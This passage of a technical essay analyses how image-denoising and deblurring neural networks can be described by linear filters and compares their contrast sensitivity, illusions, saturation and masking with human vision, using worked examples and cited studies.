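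The calculation also explains the receptive fields. In this example, the weight from green to red at each frequency is 0.34 times the difference between the light–dark gain and the pink–green gain. The light–dark gain extends to high frequencies, so its weights form a narrow blur, while those of the pink–green gain form a wide one. Subtracting the wide blur from the narrow one leaves a positive centre and a negative surround. The weights from red to red, by contrast, are a sum of blurs. Most fine detail in photographs is variation between light and dark, so the denoiser can use the green value at a pixel to improve its estimate of the red one.

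### Adding blur

Suppose that blur multiplies a wave by h before the noise is added. The error becomes (1 − gh)² S + g² σ², and the best gain is

g = hS / (h²S + σ²)

Without noise, this is 1/h, which undoes the blur exactly. The table below uses the blur from the study, converted at its assumed 70 pixels per degree of visual angle, with S = 1/f² and a lower noise power of 0.001.

| Cycles per degree | Share passed by the blur | Best gain, noise only | Best gain, blur only | Best gain, both |
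|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.20 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 1.43 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 38 | 0.12 |

The last three columns have the shapes found in the three networks, which are low-pass for denoising, high-pass for deblurring and band-pass for doing both. A small network is unlikely to reach a gain of 38, and doing so would help little because photographs have so little power at that frequency.

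The band-pass shape is less like the human CSF than it seems, because the human curve includes the blur of the eye, while the last column describes the filter alone. Blur and filter together pass 1.00, 0.95, 0.81 and 0.28 of the original wave at 1, 5, 7 and 10 cycles per degree, a steady decline with no peak. When Li and colleagues measured eye and network together, sensitivity to light–dark gratings still fell a little at low frequencies, though less than in people. The Wiener formula does not predict this drop.

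### Illusions as the effect of a filter

A restoration network learns a filter suited to damaged photographs. When the input is a clean test pattern, the network filters it anyway, and the resulting distortions may resemble an illusion. (A 17-layer denoiser that left clean patterns almost unchanged had hardly any illusions.)

Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested five illusions in grey and in colour. Most of them contain identical patches in different surroundings, and the test is whether the network's outputs for the two patches differ in the direction that people report. For the grey illusions, they did in about 80% of cases across the three shallow networks and three four-layer ones. For the colour illusions, the figure in the journal version is 66%. Retraining the restoration network from ten random starting points, or with ReLUs instead of sigmoids, did not change the pattern.

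Blur can produce some of these shifts. In White's illusion, grey bars interrupt black and white stripes, and the bars on black stripes look lighter than those on white stripes. The bars on black stripes have white stripes on either side, so their perceived shade shifts towards that of their neighbours, which psychologists call assimilation. A low-pass filter can cause a shift in the same direction because it mixes each bar with its neighbours.

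In other patterns, people see a shift away from the surroundings, called contrast (not the same as the contrast of a grating). One colour pattern has identical dots with 0.5 red, 0.5 green and no blue, on a background that is redder on the right. People see the right-hand dot as greener. The shallow restoration network instead made the right-hand dot redder (0.64 red, 0.37 green) and the left-hand dot greener (0.36 red, 0.60 green). All three shallow networks failed in this way.

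Comparing output values assumes that the output image corresponds to what a person perceives. To avoid this assumption, Gomez-Villa and colleagues simulated an experiment from Ware and Cowan's *Changes in Perceived Color Due to Chromatic Interactions* (1982). In it, an observer sees a coloured patch on a coloured surround and looks for the matching colour on a neutral background. For a network, two patches match if they produce the same output, whatever that output represents. The simulation used nine patch colours on red, green and blue surrounds, and searched the range of possible matches in steps of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

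A linear map makes a definite prediction here. For simplicity, consider only the amount of red. Let a be the sum of the receptive field's weights that fall on the patch and b the sum of those that fall on the surround. A patch of level t on a surround of level s gives an output of at + bs. On a neutral background of level w, the matching patch t′ must satisfy at′ + bw = at + bs, so

t′ = t + (b/a)(s − w)

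With a = 0.8, b = 0.2, t = 0.5, s = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the match is 0.6, so the red surround makes the patch effectively redder. The match shifts towards the surround whenever a and b are both positive, as they are for a blur. It would shift away if the surround's weights summed to a negative number.

The shallow networks shifted the patches towards the surround, a smaller effect than in humans and in the opposite direction. When applied to one of these images, the regression map also spreads the surround into the patch. The linear analysis therefore explains both why the networks have illusions and why some of those illusions don't match human ones.

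Linear filtering does not explain the human result. A linear filter can produce contrast if its surround is negative, but the human CSF for colour is low-pass, so a filter of that shape would predict assimilation for people as well. Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from the nonlinear part of human vision. The original experiment is consistent with a more complicated mechanism. Ware and Cowan found that changes in the eye's receptors alone or in the opponent channels alone could not explain the overall pattern, but changes at both levels gave a reasonable fit.

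### Networks or image statistics?

A matrix can have the same human-like filters as a deep network, so the filters alone don't show that deep networks have something in common with the visual system. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) points out that when image statistics are the same at every position, the best linear denoiser is a convolution with a single, fairly compact filter. The convolution therefore doesn't have to be built in. *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) similarly notes that image statistics can explain why denoisers rely on nearby pixels, which researchers had attributed to network design.

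Li and colleagues measured the distance between each restorer's curve and human CSFs, on a scale where human sensitivity peaks at about 200. Their optimal linear restorer had a distance of 24.4, while two-layer networks had distances of 24.5 with ReLUs and 26.9 with sigmoids. The resemblance therefore doesn't depend on a deep network, at least for this task.

These distances understate every restorer's mismatch with the human data, because Li and colleagues first rescaled each set of curves in height and frequency to fit that data as well as possible. Gomez-Villa and colleagues did not rescale their curves, but their frequency axis depends on the assumed 70 pixels per degree, and a denoiser's cut-off depends on the chosen noise level. The relative bandwidths of the three channels are therefore better evidence of a resemblance than their absolute values.

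The distance from the human curves also depended on the training task. When Li and colleagues trained a two-layer network only to correct for bluish or reddish lighting, the distance was 34.9 or 42.6, compared with 28.4 for the same network trained to remove blur and noise. (The latter distance was 24.5 in another experiment, so differences of a few points mean little.) A four-layer network had a distance of 25.4 when trained to repair damaged images and 39.2 when trained only to reproduce undamaged ones. In the second case, its filters were wide and the same for all three colours. This agrees with the Wiener formula, in which the best gain without blur or noise is 1 at every frequency, whatever the statistics of the images.

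Training on Pink Panther cartoons gave a distance of 26.0, about the same as training on photographs, so the training images do not have to be photographs. Like photographs, cartoons consist of smooth areas separated by edges, so their power is likely to be concentrated at low frequencies too.

The mismatches with human vision also fit this explanation. In nearly all of Li and colleagues' networks, the yellow–blue channel was more sensitive than the red–green one, the reverse of the human order. The made-up correlations above produce the networks' order, with three times as much power in orange–blue as in pink–green. Minimising squared error does not specifically favour red–green differences, but people may need them for purposes that squared error doesn't capture.

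It is harder to tell from the resemblance to human vision what early vision is for. Gomez-Villa and colleagues take the resemblance as support for the idea that the visual system minimises errors in its picture of natural scenes. A rival idea is that it removes redundancy by making its signals uncorrelated. Both ideas predict waves and opponent colours, because the ideal denoiser and the covariance matrix of the images have the same eigenvectors, but they predict different gains. Removing redundancy means giving every frequency equal power, which requires gains that rise in proportion to frequency, while a denoiser's gains fall. The human light–dark curve rises at low frequencies and falls at high ones, so redundancy removal could account for the rise, which the Wiener gain does not predict.

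## How gain changes with contrast

For a given grating, a matrix has the same gain at every contrast. If M is the matrix, b the grating and c its contrast, then M(cb) = c(Mb). The contrast response curve, which plots output amplitude against contrast for one frequency, is therefore a straight line for every matrix, whether Jacobian or regression map. *Stimulus Contrast and Retinogeniculate Signal Processing* reports that neurons in the retina, the lateral geniculate nucleus and the primary visual cortex saturate at contrasts below 100%, so their curves bend. One has to feed a network gratings of several contrasts to find out whether it also saturates.

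### The describing function

Since the 1930s, control engineers have handled saturation by giving a nonlinear system a separate transfer function for each input amplitude. One feeds in a wave of amplitude A, keeps only the part of the output that has the same frequency, and divides its amplitude by A. The result, as a function of A, is the describing function. For a unit f that acts on each sample separately and treats positive and negative inputs alike, so that f(−x) = −f(x), it is

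N(A) = (2/πA) ∫ f(A sin θ) sin θ dθ,  with θ running from 0 to π

The integral measures how much of the original sine wave remains in the distorted one. For tanh, N(A) is about 1 − A²/4 when A is small, so very faint waves keep the gain of 1 the Jacobian predicts. At A = 1 the gain is 0.81. A very strong wave comes out as a square wave between −1 and 1. Its component at the original frequency has an amplitude of 4/π, or about 1.27, so N(A) approaches 1.27/A.

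The eight-sample network from the earlier example, y = w₂ * tanh(w₁ * x), sharpens its input, applies tanh and then blurs the result. Its gain at a given frequency is the gain of w₁, times N at the amplitude of w₁'s output, times the gain of w₂. The table gives the results for a long signal around a level of 0.

| Frequency | Gain, very faint wave | Gain, amplitude 1 | Gain, amplitude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
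| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| π/4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| π/2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 3π/4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

At amplitude 1, the gain is about 9% lower at π/4 and 29% lower at 3π/4, so the curve changes shape as well as height. The sharpening filter shrinks the coarser wave to 0.65 before it reaches tanh but enlarges the finer one to 1.35, so the finer one saturates more. By amplitude 3, the peak at π/4 has disappeared and the network is low-pass. For still stronger waves, tanh produces nearly the same square wave however much the sharpening filter amplifies its input, so only the blurring filter affects the relative heights of the outputs.

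These figures assume that the samples fall on every part of the wave, so the signal has to be long and its frequency slightly different from π/2. At exactly π/2, each cycle has only four samples, and shifting the wave changes the gain. At amplitude 1, the gain is 0.38 if the samples are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0.43 if they are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71.

The describing function ignores the harmonics, which are the waves that tanh adds at three, five and higher odd multiples of the input frequency. This has little effect for an input at π/4, because the third harmonic has an amplitude of only 0.018 after tanh and the blurring filter reduces it to 0.003, compared with 0.50 for the main wave. The effect is much larger for an input at 3π/4, because aliasing moves the third harmonic to π/4, where the blurring filter passes 85% of it. The output then contains the fine wave with an amplitude of 0.141 and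 a coarse wave, absent from the input, with an amplitude of 0.087.

One could also define the gain as the standard deviation of the whole output divided by that of the input. This is easier to compute, but it counts the harmonics as part of the response. At 3π/4, the gain defined this way falls by only 16% at amplitude 1, compared with 29% under the other definition. The two definitions agree for very faint waves, because the harmonics shrink faster than the main wave as the amplitude falls.

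### Zero slope at zero contrast

In the tanh network, the Jacobian at least gives the right gain for faint gratings, and the gain declines steadily from there. Other contrast response curves start flat. Suppose that the output amplitude for a grating of contrast c is

R(c) = c² / (c² + 0.04)

| Contrast | Output amplitude | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
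| 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

The system amplifies a grating of contrast 0.2 by a factor of 2.5, but its slope at zero contrast is exactly zero, so linearising it there would predict no response to the grating. Measuring the gain at only two contrasts could also mislead. The gains at 0.07 and 0.6 are nearly equal, so those two measurements alone would suggest a linear system with a gain of about 1.5.

A good denoiser can behave like this at low contrast. Suppose a clean value is 0 with probability 8/9 and otherwise −3 or 3, and we add normal noise with a variance of 1. This distribution of clean values is the most photograph-like of those used earlier to compare regression slopes. An input close to 0 is almost certainly a clean 0 plus noise, so the slope of the ideal denoiser there is only 0.012. An input of 3 is probably a real 3, and the denoiser returns 2.5, a gain of 0.85. The Jacobian at zero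 correctly describes the response to very small inputs, but it doesn't show that the denoiser preserves the large ones, which carry all the information.

### Probing networks with simulated eyes

Li and colleagues measured gain at several contrasts because they thought a network's nonlinearity could not be seen in a single matrix. They also made the training task more like the eye's. They blurred images with a model of the eye's optics, using pupils 2, 4 or 6 millimetres wide, and then added noise to the signals of the cones, the eye's colour receptors. They took the noise level from a detailed simulation of the retina and varied it over a fourfold range. The networks learned to recover the clean cone signals, with 20,000 photographs used for training and validation. The main experiment used the middle pupil size and the middle noise level.

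To measure the gain, they passed gratings through the same simulated eye and then through the network. With H for the blur, n for the noise, N for the network and σ for the standard deviation, the gain for a grating b is

gain = σ(N(Hb + n)) / σ(b)

The gratings covered 60 frequencies from 0.5 to 35 cycles per degree and nine contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6. Each grating varied in brightness, between red and green, or between yellow and blue.

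The lowest contrast, 0.07, is 14 times the best human threshold of 0.005. Li and colleagues stopped there because no network removes all the noise, and the remaining noise adds to the standard deviation of the output. For example, if the true gain were 0.8 and the remaining noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula would give an apparent gain of 2.9 at a contrast of 0.005, nearly all of it noise. It would give 0.83 at 0.07 and 0.80 at 0.6. They checked that the effect of the noise was negligible above 0.07. In the model they used, 0.07 is also the average human threshold for brightness gratings. They could have tested lower contrasts by averaging the output over many samples of noise, but this would have taken more computation.

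Leftover noise can also look like saturation. In the illustration, the apparent gain falls as contrast rises even though the true gain is constant. With these numbers, it falls by only 3% between contrasts of 0.07 and 0.6, so a small measured decline is weak evidence of saturation, but a large one must come from the network.

Li and colleagues rescaled their curves by one factor in height and one in frequency before comparing them with human curves. They regard the height as arbitrary because doubling all of a network's outputs gives an equivalent network. The frequency scale depends on an assumed viewing distance, and they note that moderate changes in this scale resemble a change in pupil size. The three colour channels share both factors, so the rescaling cannot correct for a channel that is too weak relative to the others. A common height factor also cannot turn a gain that rises with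 contrast into one that falls.

### Saturation in two-layer networks

In the main experiment, the gain of the two-layer networks fell steadily as contrast rose. Their contrast response curves saturated at every frequency for both brightness and colour, as human curves do. The curves of the deeper networks in the same study did not saturate consistently.

The effect of contrast varied with the blur and noise used in training. Li and colleagues retrained the two-layer ReLU network for all nine combinations of pupil size and noise. In some cases with little blur and strong noise, the gain for brightness gratings increased with contrast. The shapes of the curves remained similar across all nine cases, and their distance from the human curves stayed at 25 ± 2, so this score did not reflect the reversed effect of contrast. The reversal may have the same cause as the flat start of the ideal denoiser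 above. When noise is strong, a faint pattern is more likely to be noise, and a network can reduce its error by suppressing faint patterns more than strong ones.

Saturation also does not come directly from the individual units. A ReLU never levels off for positive inputs, yet the two-layer ReLU networks saturated. Li and colleagues call this a "collective" behaviour, and two small combinations of units show how it can arise. The first is

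max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

This returns x unchanged between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range, because the second ReLU cancels any further growth in the first. Saturating units can also combine to produce a gain that rises over some range of inputs. The function 3 tanh x − tanh 2x has a slope of 1 at zero but returns 1.32 for an input of 1, even though both of its terms level off. The type of activation therefore does not reliably predict how the network's gain changes with contrast.

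Linearised versions of the two-layer networks, made from their regression maps, have the same gain at every contrast, but they came closer to the human curves than the original networks did. Linearising reduced the distance from 26.9 to 24.1 for sigmoids and from 24.5 to 22.8 for ReLUs. The human curves are based on thresholds, so a network can match them without responding correctly to strong gratings. However, linearising made the networks worse at restoring images, raising the error from between 10 and 11 to about 12.5.

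In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks on short clips from *Charade*, a 1963 film, using filters that covered five frames and 5 × 5 pixels. The test gratings moved at different speeds, with flicker rates of up to 10 cycles per second. Like human vision, all the networks and the best linear map became less sensitive to fine detail as the flicker became faster. The linear map's gain could not change with contrast, but the two-layer network consistently saturated, as human responses to moving gratings do. This experiment used only sigmoid units, so it does not show whether moving gratings would also saturate a ReLU network.

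### Contrast gain control in the retina

A saturating activation reduces the gain at the moment the signal is strong. The retina's gain changes in a more complex way. Shapley and Victor (1978), in *The effect of contrast on the transfer properties*, recorded from cats' optic tract fibres, which carry the retina's output to the brain, while varying the contrast of a grating over time. The contrast followed a sum of six or eight sine waves of different frequencies, and they measured the response at each frequency separately. They then doubled the contrast of every sine wave three times, from 0.0125 to 0.10.

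In a linear system, each response would have grown eightfold. In one cell, the response grew about threefold at 0.5 cycles per second and more than twentyfold at 15 cycles per second. The gain had therefore fallen to about three-eighths of its original value for slow flicker and risen to more than 2.5 times its original value for fast flicker. The responses also came earlier in the cycle. At 8 cycles per second, the average advance was 25° in one class of cells, called X cells, and 50° in another, called Y cells.

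Shapley and Victor ruled out a fixed saturating curve as the explanation. Such a curve would limit the largest responses most, but those often grew fastest. They also moved the grating until its light and dark bars nearly cancelled within the area the cell responds to. In one X cell, this made the response about ten times smaller but barely changed the relative gains at different flicker rates. The gains depended on the contrast of the image rather than the size of the cell's response.

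When the input was one sine wave at a time, contrast had much less effect on the shape of the gain curve. So the gain at one rate depended on what else was in the signal. A further experiment tested this by making one of eight components eight times as strong as the others. The strong component shifted the timing of the responses to the weak ones, most of all when its rate was between 4 and 15 cycles per second.

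The tanh network behaves in the opposite way. Shapley and Victor show that a system made of a linear filter, a fixed nonlinear curve and a second linear filter has, for a signal with many frequencies, a gain of approximately

k × (gain of the first filter) × (gain of the second filter)

where k depends on the strength of the whole signal but not on the frequency. This is the same effect as in Bussgang's theorem. For example, if the input to the tanh network is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 and equal power at all frequencies, k is 0.58, so the gains at π/4 and 3π/4 both fall by 42%. With single waves of amplitude 1 they fell by 9% and 29%. The network's curve changes shape for single waves and only changes height for the mixture, while the retina's changes shape mainly for the mixture. A describing function measured with single gratings would miss most of the effect in the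 retina.

Several such systems in parallel, with different filters and curves, can also change the shape of the curve for a mixture. A network with several channels contains many such systems. Shapley and Victor rejected a simple version with one path for the centre of a cell's receptive field and one for its surround, because the effect persisted for gratings too fine to stimulate the surround much. They proposed instead that a separate mechanism measures contrast over a wide area and adjusts the filter that the signal passes through.

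Later recordings suggest that the size of the effect depends on the type of cell. *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* reports that high contrast reduces gain by up to almost twofold. Raghavan, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Contrast and Luminance Gain Control in the Macaque’s Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, found that cells in the magnocellular layers lost sensitivity to slow flicker as contrast rose but stayed sensitive to fast flicker. Cells in the parvocellular layers did not adapt to contrast.

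Some artificial networks use divisive normalisation, a form of gain control that divides each unit's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. For instance, if a unit returns x / (0.2 + p), where p is the average contrast nearby, its gain is 5 on a uniform background and 1.4 where p is 0.5, but the Jacobian at uniform grey includes only the gain of 5.

Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, compared three networks with divisive normalisation against ten facts about human vision. Four of the facts concern linear behaviour, such as the bandwidth of the CSF, and six concern nonlinear behaviour, such as saturation with contrast. The network closest to human vision was modelled stage by stage on the visual system, with receptive fields set by hand. A network trained to divide images into objects matched the fewest facts.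 The later journal article, *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, nevertheless suggests that training on this task can bring out contrast nonlinearities that do not otherwise appear.

### Masking

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency and orientation. Vision scientists call this masking, and saturation can produce it. Suppose an observer with the earlier response curve, c²/(c² + 0.04), notices an increase in contrast once the response has grown by 0.01.

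| Contrast of the mask | Smallest noticeable increase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.036 |

The strong mask nearly doubles the threshold because it moves the response to the flat upper part of the curve. The weak mask lowers the threshold because it moves the response from the flat start to the steepest part. People show the same improvement, called the dipper effect, with barely visible masks. In a linear system, all three thresholds would be equal, so a single matrix fails to predict masking, just as it fails to predict saturation.

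Patterns of similar frequency mask each other most, but saturation alone does not reproduce this effect. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* illustrates the effect with a coarse test pattern that is harder to see on a coarse background than on a fine one. In the tanh network, a strong wave (the mask) pushes the units towards the flat parts of their curves, which reduces the gain for any faint wave of a different frequency. A mask of amplitude 1 multiplies that gain by 0.83 if the mask's frequency is π/4 and by 0.53 if it is 3π/4, whatever the frequency of the faint wave. To reproduce the effect, a network needs separate channels for different frequencies.

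In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested masking in 45 vision models, most of them large general-purpose networks trained on huge image collections. These models turn an image into a list of features, not another image, so there is no output wave whose amplitude could be measured. Cai and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the feature lists for two images, such as a mask alone and the same mask with a small test grating added. They also let the models accept fractional pixel values, because the steps between the usual 256 levels are often larger than human thresholds.

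If a model matched human vision, the angle would be the same for all pairs at the human threshold. No model came close for faint patterns on a uniform background. Some were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, as people are, but others, including OpenCLIP, responded erratically as frequency changed. Agreement with human vision was better for masking. As the mask became stronger, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP needed stronger test patterns at roughly the same rate as people do, especially when the mask was random noise. Some versions of these two models matched or outperformed ColorVideoVDP, an image quality measure explicitly based on human vision. Cai and colleagues suggest that training does more to make models respond like people to masking because photographs contain plenty of overlapping patterns but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds.

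Part of the agreement could come from measuring distance as an angle. Suppose that a model's features are a perfectly linear function of the image, and that a grating of contrast c adds a component at right angles to the features of the uniform field and 2c times as long. The angle from the uniform field is then arctan 2c, which levels off as c grows. Raising the contrast by 0.01 turns the features by 1.1° from a uniform field but by only 0.6° from a mask of contrast 0.5. The mask therefore doubles the threshold even though the model's features do not saturate. Cai and colleagues also tried other measures of distance and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data. Repeating the test with a measure that does not level off by itself would show how much masking remains.

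The same study tested contrast matching, in which people adjust one grating until it looks as strong as another of a different frequency. At low contrast, human settings follow the CSF, so a very fine or very coarse grating needs more contrast to match one of medium frequency. At high contrast, the settings are nearly the same for all frequencies. The human curve therefore also changes shape with contrast, so the CSF does not describe how strong clearly visible patterns look. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human settings, but both responded too weakly to the coarsest gratings.

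Multimodal language models accept images and answer in words, so they can be tested more like people. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight models patches of filtered noise and asked whether a pattern was present. They took the threshold as the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time. The correlation with the shape of the human CSF ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Qwen2.5VL-3B had the highest correlation but one of the largest errors in absolute sensitivity, and no model matched people in both respects. The results also changed with the wording of the question, such as "structure" in place of "pattern". The curves therefore depend on the whole process from image to answer and are not gains of the model's visual part.

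A yes-or-no threshold also cannot reveal saturation, because it locates only one point on the contrast response curve. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, instead asked six models to compare pairs of images for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. Qwen's judgements were closest to people's on contrast and GPT's were closest on preference, but no model matched human judgements on all three.

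## How depth changes the linear description

The corrected figures from the first comparison of restoration networks do not show that a matrix describes deep networks less well than shallow ones. The original figures did, as one might expect given that each layer adds another nonlinear step. In a second comparison, networks of different depths differed in how well they restored images but performed almost identically once linearised.

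### Denoising and deblurring at different depths

In their 2019 preprint, Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported linear fractions of 94% for a network with two hidden layers, 95% for one with four, and 40% for a 17-layer denoiser that another group had published. The restoration errors were 11%, 10% and 2% respectively, so the deepest network was much less linear than the other two and had a much lower error.

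The journal version replaces them with a more careful measurement on noisy patches and adds deblurring networks, including one with 21 layers. Errors are percentages of the clean signal.

| Task | Network | Linear fraction | Error | Error once linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 2 hidden layers | 90% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Denoising | 4 hidden layers | 93% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Denoising | 17 layers | 84% | 7.5% | 15.9% |
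| Deblurring | 2 hidden layers | 88% | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| Deblurring | 4 hidden layers | 93% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Deblurring | 21 layers | 94% | 15.0% | 15.6% |

The errors must be shares of the signal's amplitude, although Gomez-Villa and colleagues describe them as shares of its energy. In photographs with a root-mean-square value of about 130, the noise adds only 4% to the energy, so a denoiser with an error of 11% by energy would be worse than no denoiser. As a share of amplitude, the 17-layer network's 7.5% error is about 10 grey levels, whereas the preprint's 2% would have been less than 3.

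The 17-layer denoiser is still the least linear of the three denoisers, but the gap has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 9. In both tasks the linear fraction rises from two layers to four, and the deepest deblurring network is the most linear of all six networks.

Part of the remaining gap may come from fitting the regression maps to only 2,000 patches, which can inflate the unexplained energy about 2.5 times. If that factor applied here, the denoisers' unexplained amplitudes would fall from 10%, 7% and 16% to about 6%, 4% and 10%, and their linear fractions would be about 94%, 96% and 90%. Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times and found a deviation of 0.1%, but every repetition used too few patches, so all ten could share the same error.

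The shortage of patches could also explain why the best denoiser, the 17-layer network, has the worst linearised version in the last column. Its error is 15.9%, not far below the 19% of an untouched noisy image. In theory its linearised version should be the best, because the regression map of a near-ideal denoiser is close to the best linear one, which does at least as well as the matrix that scored 12.1%. But a fit to a few patches picks up more chance variation when the matrix leaves more of the network's response unexplained, and the 17-layer network has the most unexplained response.

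Deblurring may need less nonlinearity, because a linear filter can undo a known blur when there is no noise. The test images had blurs of two different widths, so a single filter could only be a compromise, but it could still remove most of the blur. The 21-layer network's 94% could also simply reflect a network that barely changes its input, since such a network is almost linear whatever its internal workings. The comparison does not include the error of the untouched blurred images, which would show how far this explanation applies.

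### Other differences between the networks

The networks differed in other ways besides depth. The four-layer networks had 24 feature maps per layer instead of eight, which gave them well over ten times as many weights. The 17-layer denoiser used batch normalisation, and the 21-layer network had recurrent units, which reuse their own earlier output. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained the smaller networks themselves but used pretrained versions of the two deep ones, so the training images and procedures also differed.

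Another problem with the comparison of illusions is that the test images contained no noise or blur, so a specialised denoiser had nothing to remove and could return them nearly unchanged. Gomez-Villa and colleagues think this explains why the two deep networks showed such weak illusions. Adding noise to the images would give the 17-layer denoiser something to remove, and might reveal illusions that the clean versions do not.

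On the clean images, the two deep networks' brightness illusions were very small, and about 60% did not go in the same direction as human illusions. Only 20% of their colour shifts were both strong and human-like, compared with 66% for the smaller networks. Yet only the deep networks shifted the dots on the red gradient away from their surroundings, as people do. In the simulated colour-matching experiment, the four-layer networks' illusions were as large as human ones but went in the wrong direction. The 21-layer network's illusions were smaller but went in the right direction.

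Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that more linear networks show stronger illusions. Their deblurring results do not fit this well, because the most linear deblurring network showed the weakest illusions.

### The same restoration task with two to eight layers

Li and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training networks of two, four, six and eight layers on the same task, recovering clean cone signals from blurred and noisy ones. These are the restoration errors with sigmoid activations.

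| Layers | Error | Error once linearised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 3.7 |

The networks' errors differ by up to 1.6, but the errors of their linearised versions differ by only 0.1. The improvement from extra layers lies in the part of the response that the matrix leaves out, so the matrix cannot explain why deeper networks restore images better.

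This follows from the choice of matrix. Li and colleagues used regression maps, which are nearly the same for all good restorers, but the networks' Jacobians at grey could still differ.

Nearly all the change in the error and in the penalty for linearising comes between two and four layers, so doubling the depth from four to eight layers did not make these networks noticeably more nonlinear on photographs. Perhaps four layers are enough to learn most of the useful nonlinearity in this task, or perhaps training did not make good use of the extra layers.

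### Why the linearised networks look more human

Linearising a two-layer network made it worse at restoring images but reduced its distance from the human CSFs by 2.8 points with sigmoids and 1.7 with ReLUs.

The two scores use different images. Restoration is scored on photographs, where a network does better if it treats a sharp edge differently from noise of the same frequency, which a matrix cannot do. The CSF score uses gratings on a uniform field. Training photographs contain hardly any of these, so a network can respond to them in peculiar ways without increasing its restoration error. A regression map applies the network's average treatment of photographs to gratings as well, so it cannot treat gratings separately. That average is close to the best linear restorer, a filter that already looks fairly human for statistical reasons, so linearising tends to bring a network closer to that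 filter.

Deeper networks departed from human vision in two ways, and linearising removed only one of them. At eight layers, the gain for red–green gratings was too low compared with human sensitivity, even in the linearised network. The low gain must therefore come at least partly from how the network processes photographs on average, which does not depend on its nonlinear response to gratings. A likely reason is that red–green variation has little power in photographs, so attenuating it adds little to the squared error.

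The deeper networks also departed from human behaviour in their contrast response curves, which were often straight or expansive (the output grew faster than the contrast). The curves of the two-layer networks saturated, as human ones do. Linearisation removed this difference, but only because every matrix has a straight contrast response curve. It also removed the human-like saturation of the two-layer networks, so it cannot count as an improvement in this respect.

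An expansive curve may be a sign of good denoising, since an ideal denoiser can suppress faint inputs more than strong ones. Deeper networks can better approximate this behaviour. If that is what happened, their response to contrast became less human-like because they got better at denoising.

### How much rests on one training run

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design give different networks. Li and colleagues retrained two of their designs 20 more times each and trained the other 49 only once. The depth comparison covers eight designs (four depths with each of two activations), so they trained at least six of these only once.

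Small differences are the least reliable. The two-layer ReLU network's distance from the human curves varied by nearly four points between experiments, more than the 2.4-point difference between sigmoids and ReLUs at that depth. The effect of linearising is more reliable because it compares one trained network with its own linear version, although another run might have given a larger or smaller change. Among the restoration errors, the difference between six and eight layers may be due to chance alone, while the fall from 10.3 to 8.9 is seven times as large.

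Deep networks can also be harder to train. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on video with sigmoid activations, and report that an eight-layer network failed to converge. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so by the chain rule, eight layers of sigmoids contribute a factor of at most 1/65,536 to the derivatives used to adjust the first layers. Larger weights can compensate, but only if training produces them. A deep network's poor match with human vision can thus reflect unfinished training as well as depth.

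The illusion results for the two-layer and four-layer restoration networks held for ten random starting points, so they have better support than the results for the two deep networks, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues did not retrain.

### How curvature builds up over layers

The chain rule shows what depth does to nonlinearity. Take a chain of functions, each with one input and one output, and let f be the whole chain. Its slope f′ is the product of the layers' slopes s₁, s₂ and so on, each evaluated at the value that reaches that layer. Differentiating the product gives one term per layer. After division by f′, the result is

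f″/f′ = c₁ + c₂ s₁ + c₃ s₁ s₂ + …

where cᵢ is layer i's own second derivative divided by its slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, call this ratio normalised curvature. They divide by the slope because doubling a network's output also doubles its second derivative, though the network is no less linear than before.

Curvature can accumulate with depth because every layer adds a term. Each term is multiplied by the slopes of all the earlier layers, so the slopes affect how fast the total grows. For example, if each of eight layers has a normalised curvature of 1 and every slope is 1, the total is 8. If every slope is 2, the signal is stretched further at each layer and the total is 255. If every slope is 1/2, the total is just below 2, and adding more layers would never raise it above 2.

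The terms can also have opposite signs and cancel. An exponential followed by a logarithm returns its input exactly, though both functions are strongly curved. In the formula, the exponential contributes 1 and the logarithm −1 for every input. A later layer of a network can in principle cancel the curvature of an earlier one in the same way.

Even when the terms all have the same sign, the scale of the weights can matter more than the number of layers. The table compares a chain of tanh x layers with a chain of 4 tanh(x/4) layers, both given an input of 0.3. Both types of layer have slope 1 at zero, so the Jacobian of each chain at zero is 1 at every depth.

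| Layers | Output/input, tanh x | Output/input, 4 tanh(x/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
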